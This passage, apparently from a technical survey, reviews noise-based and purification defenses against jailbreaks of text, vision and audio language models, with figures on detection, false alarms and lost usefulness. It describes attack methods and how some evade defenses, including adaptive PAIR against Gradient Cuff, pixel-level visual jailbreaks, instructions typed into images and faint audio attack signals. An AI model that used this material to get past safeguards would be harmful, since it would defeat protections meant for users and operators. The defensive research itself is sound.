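Noise can also make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Pratap and colleagues suspected that SmoothLLM's typos had this effect, but their evidence was thin. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*. They gave 17 models 450 harmful requests with no jailbreak added, and then 25 slightly garbled versions of each. The maximum rise in compliance ranged from 11 to 21 percentage points across the safety-trained models.

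However, the garbled requests had 25 attempts to succeed, compared with one for the clean request. In a further test, the models chose their words partly at random, so the clean request could also get 25 different answers. Adding typos under these conditions mostly lowered compliance. Much of the original rise therefore probably came from the repeated attempts, and less from any damage typos do to safety training.

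This matters most for a defense that answers a single altered copy of a request, because an attacker can resubmit the request and get new noise each time. A majority vote is much less vulnerable because one copy on which the jailbreak succeeds doesn't decide the result.

Noise on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between its layers, is a separate issue because nobody can add it by typing. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* that safety-trained models can give unsafe answers after only minor changes to these activations. An operator who added noise to them as a defense would risk causing similar failures.

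RESTA adds its noise before the first layer, which places it between these two cases. Hase and colleagues tested it only on jailbreaks, so we don't yet know whether embedding noise makes a model comply with plain harmful requests.

### Searching for a refusal

An attacker usually starts with a request that the model refuses and revises it until the model complies. A working jailbreak is therefore likely to have many similar versions that the model refuses, while an ordinary question has few or none. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) uses this idea to build a detector. The detector repeatedly changes the prompt's embeddings and rejects the prompt if the model refuses within a fixed number of tries. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt.

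Lin and colleagues first tried many kinds of noise by brute force. Noise on the last token of the prompt worked better than noise on the most harmful words or on the words that set up a fictional story. Changing one number in an embedding worked as well as changing twenty. Noise on the activations looks like a poor defense because it rarely produced a refusal, had to be very strong to do so, and worked worse in deeper layers.

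As the noise grew stronger, the model alternated between refusing and complying normally, until it began to write gibberish. This is hard to reconcile with the guarantee for Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, which assumes that more damage steadily raises the chance of a refusal.

Because the right strength is hard to guess, Lin and colleagues found the nearest real token to each of about 1,000 altered embeddings that had produced refusals. Most were close to one of a few "anchor" tokens. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, three word fragments accounted for 90% of them. For Qwen2.5, the most common anchor was "aquarium", with 59%. Nobody has explained why moving a token toward "aquarium" should lead a model to refuse.

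The detector moves a token toward each anchor in four steps and checks the model's answer after each step. If it finds no refusal, it tries random strengths until the budget runs out. These are the shares of successful jailbreaks that it caught and of harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged, in percent:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | RandomSearch | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms, AlpacaEval | False alarms, InstructionFollowing |
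|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 99 | 100 | 88 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 100 | 87 | 98 | 52 | 0 | 0 |

The detector does very well against PAIR, which most other perturbation defenses handle badly. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that collects and reuses jailbreak strategies, is harder to detect. It succeeded against undefended Qwen2.5 60% of the time, and the detector caught about half of those prompts, reducing the success rate to 29%. Lin and colleagues write that they could always find noise that makes a model refuse a jailbreak. If so, the detector's search often reaches its limit before finding that noise.

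The anchors came from 30 prompts produced by the same kinds of attack as the test prompts, so the detector might do worse on a new kind of attack. However, anchors found on Qwen2.5 still gave an 87% defense success rate on the newer Qwen3.

Lin and colleagues also ran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo directly against the defended models. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose only from 0% to 2%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 26% to 33%. Neither attack uses the model's gradients, so these tests don't cover an attacker who uses the model's weights to search for prompts that still work despite the noise.

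The comparison with RESTA deserves some caution because Lin and colleagues probably copied the RESTA figures for Vicuna instead of running RESTA on the same prompts. After rounding, the figures match the ones Hase and colleagues had published. The RESTA row also combines attack results from two kinds of noise with usefulness scores from only one of them.

The detector needs access to the embeddings, which users of a closed model don't have. For that case, Lin and colleagues find the noise on an open model, replace the altered tokens with the nearest real words, and send the resulting substitute prompt to the closed model. One substitute caught 33% of PAIR attacks on GPT-4.1 and 27% on Gemini 2.5. With many substitutes, any one of which could trigger the alarm, the rates rose to 71% and 83%. Each added substitute can also flag an honest user, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for this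 version.

### Comparing the answers

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier detector, makes eight altered versions of a prompt, has the model answer each one, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it flags the prompt. Because it doesn't look for refusals, it can also catch prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to divert the model from its task and may never cause a refusal.

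The test set had 4,000 text attacks, half of them injections, and 6,000 harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that JailGuard flagged), and the false-alarm rates below follow from these figures:

| How JailGuard alters the text | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insert punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% |
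| Replace words with synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Translate | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| Insert mask symbols, mostly in repetitive sentences | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Mixture of punctuation, translation and mask symbols | 86.1% | 13.8% |

The mask symbols go mainly into the sentences with the most frequent words, because role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat the name and rules of their character. Synonyms and translation cause more false alarms because they slightly change what an honest user asked. On images, JailGuard flagged 88.3% of attacks and 20.7% of harmless inputs. These rates may somewhat overstate JailGuard's performance, since Zhang and colleagues chose the mixture and the threshold on 70% of the data and then reported results on the whole set.

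Open-ended requests are also a likely source of false alarms. Eight answers to "Write a poem about my dog" could differ a great deal even if nobody had altered the prompt, whereas a detector that looks for refusals would not flag them. However, JailGuard doesn't react to individual words. In the same tests, a language model used as a filter flagged a request for a list of red wines because the user asked for "bullets", and JailGuard let it pass.

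### Measuring how easily the model changes its mind

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, also look for refusals, but they measure how often the model refuses and how quickly that rate changes under noise. Let f be the share of N answers to a prompt that are not refusals. If f is below one half, the system rejects the prompt at once. If not, it adds a small random vector to all the token embeddings, measures f again, and repeats this for P different vectors. The results give an estimate of the slope of f:

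$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(e \oplus \mu u_i) - f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

Here e stands for the prompt's embeddings, u_i is the i-th random vector, ⊕ means adding that vector to each token, and μ (mu) sets its size. The system rejects the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold so that the system refuses no more than, say, 5% of a sample of harmless prompts. With N and P both equal to 10, an accepted prompt requires the model to generate 110 answers.

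Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the refusal rate changes more steeply around jailbreaks than around harmless prompts. The estimated slope also includes chance variation in the model's answers. If the model never refuses, every f is 1 and g is exactly zero. But if it refuses a prompt 30% of the time, with or without noise, two averages of ten answers will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. Dividing that by the paper's μ of 0.02 gives an apparent slope of 10 when the true slope is zero. The detector will therefore tend to flag any prompt that the model sometimes refuses, whatever the reason.

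In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Larsen tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings that differed only in the random seed and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the model refused under some settings and complied under others. So when a model refuses a noisy copy of a prompt, the cause may be random sampling rather than the noise.

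Gradient Cuff's own results help to separate the two effects, because the first step uses no noise. It just asks the same question ten times. These are averages over six kinds of attack:

| Model | Steps used | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Repetition only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 | Repetition and noise | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna | Repetition only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
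| Vicuna | Repetition and noise | 74.3% | 3.4% |

On Llama 2, repetition alone accounts for most of the rejections. Many of these prompts would probably have failed without any defense, because Hu and colleagues counted every attack prompt, not just the successful ones. On Vicuna, the undefended model already refused 23.3%, so repetition added little and the second step accounted for most of the increase. Part of that increase may also come from repetition, since the second step generates 100 more answers. A control with 100 more answers to the unaltered prompt would show how much the noise contributes.

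A version of PAIR that targeted the defense cut the rejection rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%, though it made almost no difference on Llama 2. The goal of such an attack is to find a prompt that the model almost never refuses, with or without noise, because that leaves the detector nothing to measure.

### What a false alarm costs

SmoothLLM and RESTA make the model less useful to everyone. A detector wrongly refuses some honest users, but the rest only wait longer for a response. On InstructionFollowing, Vicuna scores 47.0% with or without Lin and colleagues' detector, compared with 27.5% under RESTA's strongest setting.

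The test also delays honest users the most. Lin and colleagues' search stops as soon as it finds a refusal, which took about 3 to 18 tries on average, depending on the model. A harmless prompt ideally never produces a refusal, so the search uses every allowed try. The detection rate reaches about 90% with 50 tries and keeps improving up to 300. Each try could end after the first few words, when a refusal is usually recognizable, but an operator would still run dozens of short tests before each ordinary answer.

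False alarms also look rarer in a test set than they would in service. Attacks made up 40% of the text prompts Zhang and colleagues used. If an operator instead received 100,000 prompts, of which 100 were attacks, JailGuard would flag 86 of the attacks and about 13,800 harmless prompts at its measured rates. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would lead to about 1,000 harmless prompts being refused.

Those users would probably not be a random sample. As with SmoothLLM's strict threshold, a single refusal is enough to reject a prompt, so small risks add up. If a question about medication doses has an independent 2% chance of being refused on each try, it has about a 64% chance of being rejected over 50 tries. A recipe question might have almost no chance of being refused, however many tries are made. An average false-alarm rate of 1% could therefore mean that a nurse or a security researcher is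 refused repeatedly while most people never notice the detector. Asking again will seldom help, because the question is just as likely to be refused the second time.

The published false-alarm rates don't cover harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Lin and colleagues used general instructions, and Hu and colleagues removed the queries marked as toxic from their harmless set. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes wrongly rejecting harmless content that resembles harmful content as a critical and underexplored failure of guardrails in general. Detectors that look for refusals seem likely to share this failure, since they use the model's own tendency to refuse as their signal and then amplify it.

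An operator could reduce the penalty by altering only the prompts that the detector flags, as Jain and colleagues suggested for paraphrasing. If RESTA were applied to those prompts, the nurse would have a fair chance of getting an answer, but some detected attacks could also get through. RESTA let about three in ten PAIR prompts through on Vicuna even at σ = 1.0.

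## Noise and diffusion cleaning for images

Images are easy to attack because attackers can change pixel values by tiny amounts. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* to build images meant to jailbreak a model on many different harmful requests.

The same continuity also helps the defender. Heavy random noise makes two slightly different photographs hard to tell apart, so a vote over noisy copies should come out nearly the same for both. In theory, this gives images a simpler and stronger guarantee than any available for tokens.

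### The Gaussian certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee for randomized smoothing. The noise is Gaussian (bell-curve) and has a typical size σ for every color value, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is full brightness. Suppose there are two possible labels and a share p_A of all noisy copies would get the winning one. No alteration shorter than R can then change the result, where

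$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to the color values. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99.9% becomes 3.09.

The formula follows from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a round cloud centered on the image. An attack moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the model's label changes at a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. If 90% of the cloud is on the image's side of that boundary, the boundary is 1.28σ from the center. The vote changes only when the center reaches the boundary, so the attack must be at least 1.28σ long.

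As with the token certificates, the proof assumes nothing about the model except its average output on noisy copies of the original image. But the noisy copies of two similar images overlap much more than the masked copies of two similar prompts. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99.9%, at least 86% of the copies keep the right label after an attack of length 1, whereas masking a quarter of the tokens guaranteed only 6% after two token changes.

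Noise reduces accuracy even in plain classification. Cohen and colleagues' system could guarantee the right label against attacks with a Euclidean length below 0.5 for only 49% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that point to an inherent tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

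### From labels to answers

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in words. To allow a vote over these answers, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to label each one harmful or harmless. The method adds noise only to the image and keeps the text prompt fixed. Together, the vision-language model and the labeler act as a two-label classifier, and the Gaussian certificate applies to the resulting label.

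The labeler makes mistakes, so the verdict could be stable and still wrong. Let p be the true share of harmless answers, q the share labeled harmless, and ε the labeler's error rate. Seferis and colleagues write

$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If q is above one half and ε is below one half, p is at least q. An operator could therefore use q in the certificate without knowing ε, and the labeler's errors would only make the radius smaller than it needs to be.

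This works only if the labeler errs equally often in both directions, which real judges don't. Llama Guard, in the comparison of judges on JailbreakBench, missed 60.9% of harmful answers and flagged 9.0% of harmless ones. Suppose 30% of the noisy copies produce harmless answers and 70% produce harmful ones. A labeler with those error rates would call 70% of the answers harmless:

$$0.3 \times 0.91 + 0.7 \times 0.609 \approx 0.70$$

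Its overall error rate is about 45%, below one half, yet the theorem would certify the system as harmless out to a radius of 0.26 even though most of the system's answers are harmful. Seferis and colleagues used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, as the labeler, and they don't report how often it labeled harmful answers harmless or the reverse.

The harmful-or-harmless vote also doesn't determine which answer the user should receive. An operator could return one of the harmless answers, as SmoothLLM does, but that answer would be based on a noisy image. If the system instead answered from the original image after a harmless vote, the certificate would not cover that answer.

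Seferis and colleagues describe another version that votes on content. A language model groups answers with the same meaning, and the system returns an answer from the largest group. If most answers about noisy copies of a street photograph mention a red bus, the system returns one of those, even if a few mention a truck. This could undo some of the damage from noise, but the experiments test only the vote on harm.

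### How far the radius reaches

No finite sample can show that p_A is exactly 100%. If all of 100 noisy copies produce harmless answers, the best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the p for which such a run would have a 0.1% chance:

$$p^{100} = 0.001, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.933$$

This limits the radius even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. For σ = 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, the limits are:

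| Noisy copies | Highest provable p_A | Largest radius | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 2.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 38 seconds |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 | not given |

Now take an attack that may shift each color value by up to 16/255, or 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A 336×336 color image has 338,688 values, so the attack's length can reach

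$$\sqrt{338{,}688} \times \frac{16}{255} \approx 36.5$$

That is more than 20 times the largest radius in the table. Much smaller changes also fall outside a radius of 1.6. Shifting every value by one brightness step produces a change of length 2.3, and turning one pixel from black to white produces a change of length 1.7.

Noise of size 0.5 per value cannot hide a shift of 0.06 per value because the noise points in a random direction, while the attacker lines up hundreds of thousands of small shifts in one direction. Along that direction, the noise has a typical size of 0.5, but the attack has a length of 36.5. Certifying robustness to an attack of that length with 10,000 copies would take a σ of about 11, enough noise to hide any picture completely.

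Seferis and colleagues cite attacks of this larger size as their target. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, ran Qi and colleagues' method with limits of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, so the example above is the weakest of the three. No radius possible at Seferis and colleagues' settings covers attacks with these limits, although they describe their work as provably defending against state-of-the-art attacks. The smoothed system may well resist many of these attacks in practice, but showing this would require an ordinary attack test, and their experiments measure certified radii instead.

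A guarantee that holds within a radius also fits jailbreaks less well than it fits classification. Someone who wants a stop sign misread has to start from a picture of a stop sign, but a user who wants bomb-making instructions can upload any image, including one that looks like static, and doesn't need to stay near an innocent photograph. The guarantee makes more sense when a stranger has tampered with an honest user's picture.

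### Samples and speed

Much of Seferis and colleagues' paper is about reducing the number of noisy copies, since earlier work called for 10,000 to 100,000. For n copies, they estimate that the average radius, as a fraction of the radius with unlimited copies, is about

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where z is about 3.3 at their confidence level. They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. A hundred copies gave roughly 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and half of the radius from 10,000. The share of requests certified at a given radius fell by about 10% and 15% respectively. A small sample can also reveal early that a certificate is out of reach. One of the four requests they plotted could not be certified at all, because LLaVA mostly answered it harmfully.

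On four data-center GPUs, answering up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, almost the same as a single answer, because the GPUs processed the copies together. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for a service whose GPUs are already fully occupied by other users' requests.

The LLaVA experiments used only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the model can still describe a photograph at σ = 0.5. Wang and colleagues added milder noise, with a σ of 0.1, to the images in MM-Vet, a test of skills such as recognizing objects, reading text and doing arithmetic from pictures. InternVL2, the strongest of their three models, fell from 59.9 to 54.4 overall and from 65.4 to 53.5 on mathematics. Noise at σ = 0.5 would presumably lower scores much further.

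### Removing the noise again

Image-generating models offer a way to add noise without leaving it in the picture. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by practicing on photographs that have had more and more noise mixed in. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this ability to clean attacked images before a classifier saw them. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

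1. It mixes Gaussian noise into the image up to a chosen step t.
2. It runs the diffusion model backward from that step to produce a clean-looking image.
3. It passes this image to the protected model.

At step t, the mixture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

where x is the incoming image, z is random noise, and a_t falls from 1 toward 0 as t grows. An attacked image and its original become harder to distinguish as the noise increases, so the backward run should lead to similar pictures. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes the difficulty of choosing t: with too little noise the attack survives, and with too much the meaning of the picture is lost.

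Nie and colleagues name two other weaknesses of DiffPure. Its cleaning time grows in proportion to the number of diffusion steps, which makes it too slow for real-time use, and it cannot defend against attacks that change an image's colors. However, it needs only one answer from the protected model, while defenses that take a vote need many.

### When noise weakens safeguards

Wang and colleagues found that random noise can make vision-language models less safe even without an attack. They paired images with 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. They counted a response as toxic if an automatic scorer rated it above 0.5 on any of several kinds of toxicity. MiniGPT-4 gave a toxic response 34.8% of the time with a clean image and 44.1% of the time with noise of 30/255.

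These figures are shares of all responses, so the rise doesn't come from repeated attempts, whereas much of the rise from random typos in text seems to have. Seven models showed some increase, including newer ones such as Qwen2.5-VL, which went from 36.8% to 39.3% at the same noise level. Llama 3.2 Vision barely changed, from 45.4% to 46.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had seldom seen noisy images in training, so noise creates conditions their safety training didn't cover.

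The measure counts much milder harms than a typical jailbreak test. A quarter of MiniGPT-4's responses to the clean image passed the threshold for profanity, while only 2% passed the threshold for threats. The finding is good evidence that noise makes a model's responses less restrained, but it doesn't show that noise makes a model more likely to give instructions for crimes such as bank robbery.

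This is awkward for DiffPure, because its cleaned images still contain traces of noise. When Wang and colleagues used it to clean attacked images for MiniGPT-4, the shares of toxic responses, in percent, were:

| Attack limit | Not cleaned | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 37.7 |
| 32/255 | 59.4 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| 64/255 | 67.2 | 44.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 |

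Cleaning removes most of the attack's effect, but most results stay close to the 44.1% for a noisy image instead of returning to the 34.8% for a clean one. Wang and colleagues subtracted the original image from the cleaned one and found that, after 50 to 150 steps, the differences in pixel values roughly followed a bell curve, unlike the attack's own pattern. They conclude that DiffPure turns an attack into something like ordinary noise.

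Their explanation fits the numbers, but they don't report a control in which DiffPure cleans an image that has neither noise nor an attack. The cleaning also shrinks the image to 256×256 pixels and enlarges it again. If blur or lost detail also weakens MiniGPT-4's safety behavior, the cleaned images would score poorly even without leftover noise.

### DiffPure-VLM

If cleaning leaves noise in an image, the model can be trained to handle it. Wang and colleagues' DiffPure-VLM combines DiffPure with extra training on their Robust-VLGuard dataset, which has 4,467 general tasks and 2,000 safety examples, half of which pair a harmful request with an unrelated image or no image. During training, they added noise with a σ between 0.01 and 0.15 to 70% of the images. They adjusted only the part of the model that processes images, plus one connecting layer in MiniGPT-4. Training took about three hours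 on one GPU.

These are the results before any attack or cleaning, with toxic responses in percent:

| Model | Toxic, clean image | Toxic, noisy image | MM-Vet, clean | MM-Vet, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 50.5 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 54.4 |
| InternVL2, retrained | 29.9 | 34.5 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.7 | 60.1 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained | 43.6 | 42.3 | 30.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8 | 44.1 | 26.7 | 24.0 |
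| MiniGPT-4, retrained | 16.0 | 16.5 | 26.9 | 27.3 |

The retraining nearly removes the effect of noise on MiniGPT-4 and lowers the other two models' MM-Vet scores on clean images by about three points each. An older safety dataset, VLGuard, makes InternVL2 slightly less toxic on clean images but cuts its MM-Vet score by 17 points, to 42.9. Most of the safety improvement also appears on clean images, so it probably comes from the safety examples rather than from training on noisy images.

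Retraining alone does little against a deliberate attack. With changes to the image limited to 32/255, attacked images still drew toxic responses from the retrained InternVL2, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 70.6%, 62.5% and 53.7% of the time. After 100 steps of cleaning, the rates fell to 33.4%, 44.1% and 15.2%, close to those for clean images. Cleaning took more than 50 steps to counter the strongest attacks, and Wang and colleagues recommend 100. On the retrained LLaVA-1.5, the toxic response rate was 43.9% with 50 steps of cleaning and 48.9% with JailGuard, the detector that compares several answers.

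The MM-Vet scores cover clean and noisy images but not images processed by DiffPure-VLM, as honest users' pictures would be. At 100 steps, a diffusion model might redraw small print or a distant face. Evidence of how much the defense reduces usefulness for ordinary users therefore has to come from other studies.

### DiffCAP's stopping rule

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, measured the loss of benign usefulness and tried to reduce it. DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every image, while their method, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps until the picture's meaning seems to have settled. After each step, the image encoder CLIP converts the picture into an embedding, which DiffCAP compares with the embedding from the step before. Once their cosine similarity reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and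 runs the diffusion model backward.

The idea is that an attack depends on a delicate pattern, so the first few additions of noise change an attacked image's embedding a lot, and later ones change it less. To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable, then used the clean images' average score.

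They tested DiffCAP on captions and on questions about pictures, using attacks meant to ruin the answers. For captions, the score is CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches ones written by people. For questions, it is accuracy in percent. TextVQA asks about words in photographs, such as those on signs. The results for LLaVA-1.5 include JPEG-DL, a trainable form of JPEG compression, and the attack limit was 4/255:

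| Defense | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 68.8 | 45.8 | 34.6 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

On clean images, DiffCAP does not measurably reduce caption quality, and it lowers scores on general questions by about four points. The loss is much larger on TextVQA, where LLaVA loses about a quarter of its correct answers with DiffCAP and more than two fifths with DiffPure. Cleaning can make letters in a photograph unreadable, much as typos can corrupt digits in a prompt. A caption can still be accurate if the background is blurred, but a user who photographs a departure board needs the model to read the exact time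 of the train.

DiffCAP is also faster, at 1.1 seconds per image compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. However, for attacks with limits above 4/255, Fu and colleagues supplemented the stopping rule with a minimum amount of noise to make sure the cleaning was sufficient. An operator doesn't know how strong the next attack will be, so the minimum would have to apply to every image, including those that DiffCAP would otherwise have barely changed.

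The method comes with a theorem that an attacked image regains its original label after enough noise. The theorem rearranges the Gaussian certificate and requires σ to be larger than the attack's length divided by Φ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the share of noisy copies of the clean image that keep the right label. An attack with a limit of 4/255 on a 224×224 color image can have a length of 6.1, so σ would have to be about 2 even if p_A were 99.9%. DiffPure's usual σ is about 0.26, and DiffCAP usually stops earlier. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results, which probably reflect how fragile the tested attacks were.

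Fu and colleagues also attacked the whole system, using 100 images per dataset. Because the cleaning step is hard to differentiate, their attack calculated gradients as if that step left the image unchanged, and averaged over three random runs. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, LLaVA's caption score on one dataset was 114.9, compared with 125.9 without attack or defense. These attacks tried to spoil captions, so they don't show how well DiffCAP would resist an attacker seeking harmful answers.

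The only jailbreak test used 40 harmful requests. MiniGPT-4 answered 16 of them when given a clean image, 24 when the image was attacked with Qi and colleagues' method, and 14 when DiffCAP was applied to the attacked image. As with paraphrasing, removing the attack returns the model to its usual behavior, and MiniGPT-4 complies with about two in five harmful requests even without an attack. The test is also too small to rule out the problem that Wang and colleagues found, because chance could hide a ten-point rise in the compliance rate from leftover noise.

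### Cleaning the image and the text together

An attacker can put part of a jailbreak in the image and part in the prompt, so some defenses treat both. *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cleans the image and the text separately, then appends a defensive suffix written by a small trained model. According to *CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025), BlueSuffix uses DiffPure to clean images, so its image stage probably inherits DiffPure's difficulty with words in photographs.

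Zhu and colleagues' own system, CoDefend, replaces DiffPure with a diffusion model trained specifically for cleaning attacked images. They started from InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures according to written instructions, and trained it on pairs of attacked and clean images with the instruction to remove adversarial noise. DiffPure's model was trained only on what photographs look like in general, while CoDefend's was also trained on examples of what to remove, which should help it leave the rest of the image alone. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 then writes a protective phrase to put before the user's question.

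On clean images, the trained cleaner, CoDefend, lowered caption quality less than DiffPure did. Zhu and colleagues scored captions by similarity in meaning. DiffPure lowered the scores of the three models tested by 9.7% to 16.5%, compared with 4.2% to 5.7% for CoDefend. The researchers don't report accuracy on questions about clean images, where reading small text would matter most.

CoDefend trained its image cleaner on one kind of attack and tested it on others. In these tests, DiffPure sometimes left accuracy lower than the attack alone did. Under an attack called VLAttack, the model BLIP answered 50.4% of questions correctly with no defense, 44.5% after DiffPure, and 58.8% after CoDefend's image cleaning. Adding the protective phrase to the user's question brought BLIP back down to 50.4%, erasing the gain from image cleaning. The phrase also lowered BLIP's accuracy by six to eight points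 on two other attacks that were not in the training data, but it helped or made no difference for the other two models.

Both cleaners reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero, but these tests counted an attack as successful if it forced a wrong caption. Zhu and colleagues did not test requests for harmful answers, so CoDefend's value as a jailbreak defense is still unknown.

### Harmful instructions written in the picture

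Some attackers, as in FigStep, type the harmful request into an image and ask the model to follow the instructions there. Wang and colleagues mention this kind of attack, but they designed DiffPure-VLM to defend against optimized pixel changes.

Cleaning is unlikely to stop instructions printed in an image, because the words are part of what the picture shows. A good purifier keeps street signs readable, and large printed instructions are easier to preserve. After DiffCAP cleaning, LLaVA still answered about three quarters as many TextVQA questions correctly as before, and those questions ask about words in photographs, including small or slanted ones. Enough noise to make typed instructions illegible would also ruin receipts, forms and screenshots of error messages.

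The Gaussian certificate doesn't help against typed text either, because blackening a single white pixel changes the image by more than a radius of 1.6, and a typed sentence blackens hundreds. An operator could extract the words from each image and run a text filter on them, but any protection would then come from the filter.

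## Compression, noise and denoising for audio

Audio-language models take speech or other sounds as input and answer in text or speech. A spoken jailbreak can work through its words, the speaker's delivery, or an optimized signal hidden in the recording. Noise, compression and denoising can remove the hidden signal. They leave the words in place because honest users need to be understood, just as image cleaning leaves printed instructions readable.

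### Words, delivery and signal

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks into rough categories that include attacks on the words and attacks on delivery. The simplest attack on the words is to read a text jailbreak aloud. Attacks on delivery change the accent, emotion, age or speed of the voice, and some also translate the request into another language. A little noise leaves the words and most accents and emotions intact.

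An operator could remove the delivery completely by transcribing the recording and giving the model only the text. This would also discard tone of voice, which some honest users want the model to hear, and might make text jailbreaks more likely to succeed. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) converted text jailbreaks to speech and found they succeeded 9.1% of the time against models that process sound directly, compared with 42.7% against text models.

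The transcript can also be wrong. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) found that their attack signal tended to garble the most sensitive words. The speech recognizer Whisper transcribed one request to build a bomb as a request to build a van, which a text filter would not flag.

Optimized attack signals can work even when they are extremely faint. In *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), the signals were on average 62 to 68 decibels weaker than the speech. The speech therefore carried more than a million times as much energy as the attack, which still succeeded over 90% of the time.

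### Added noise

Peri and colleagues defended their models by adding white noise, an even hiss across all frequencies, to every recording. They describe this as a simplified form of randomized smoothing, because the model answers one noisy copy and there is no vote. In the table, a noise level of 60 decibels means that the noise is 60 decibels weaker than the speech, so 30 decibels is the louder setting. All other figures are percentages:

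| Model | Attack success, no noise | At 60 dB | At 30 dB | Helpful answers, no noise | At 60 dB | At 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.9 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral with extra safety training | 93.9 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 81 | 73 | 69 |

Noise about as faint as the attack itself was enough to stop most attacks, much as a few typos stop most GCG suffixes.

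With noise added to the audio, the models gave 7 to 12 fewer helpful answers to 100 harmless questions, a drop Peri and colleagues call minimal. Some of the drop may be chance, since making the noise a thousand times more powerful hardly changed it for the two Mistral models. Still, all six scores with noise were lower than those without it.

The defense did much worse when the attacker optimized the signal with the noise in place. Against Flan-T5 with noise at 24 decibels, 68.2% of attacks succeeded. The attack signal had to be far louder, only 10 decibels weaker than the speech, so a listener would notice it. As with images, a noticeable attack helps the defense only if a stranger is tampering with an honest user's recording. Peri and colleagues stopped each attack after 100 steps and expect that a longer search could succeed more often.

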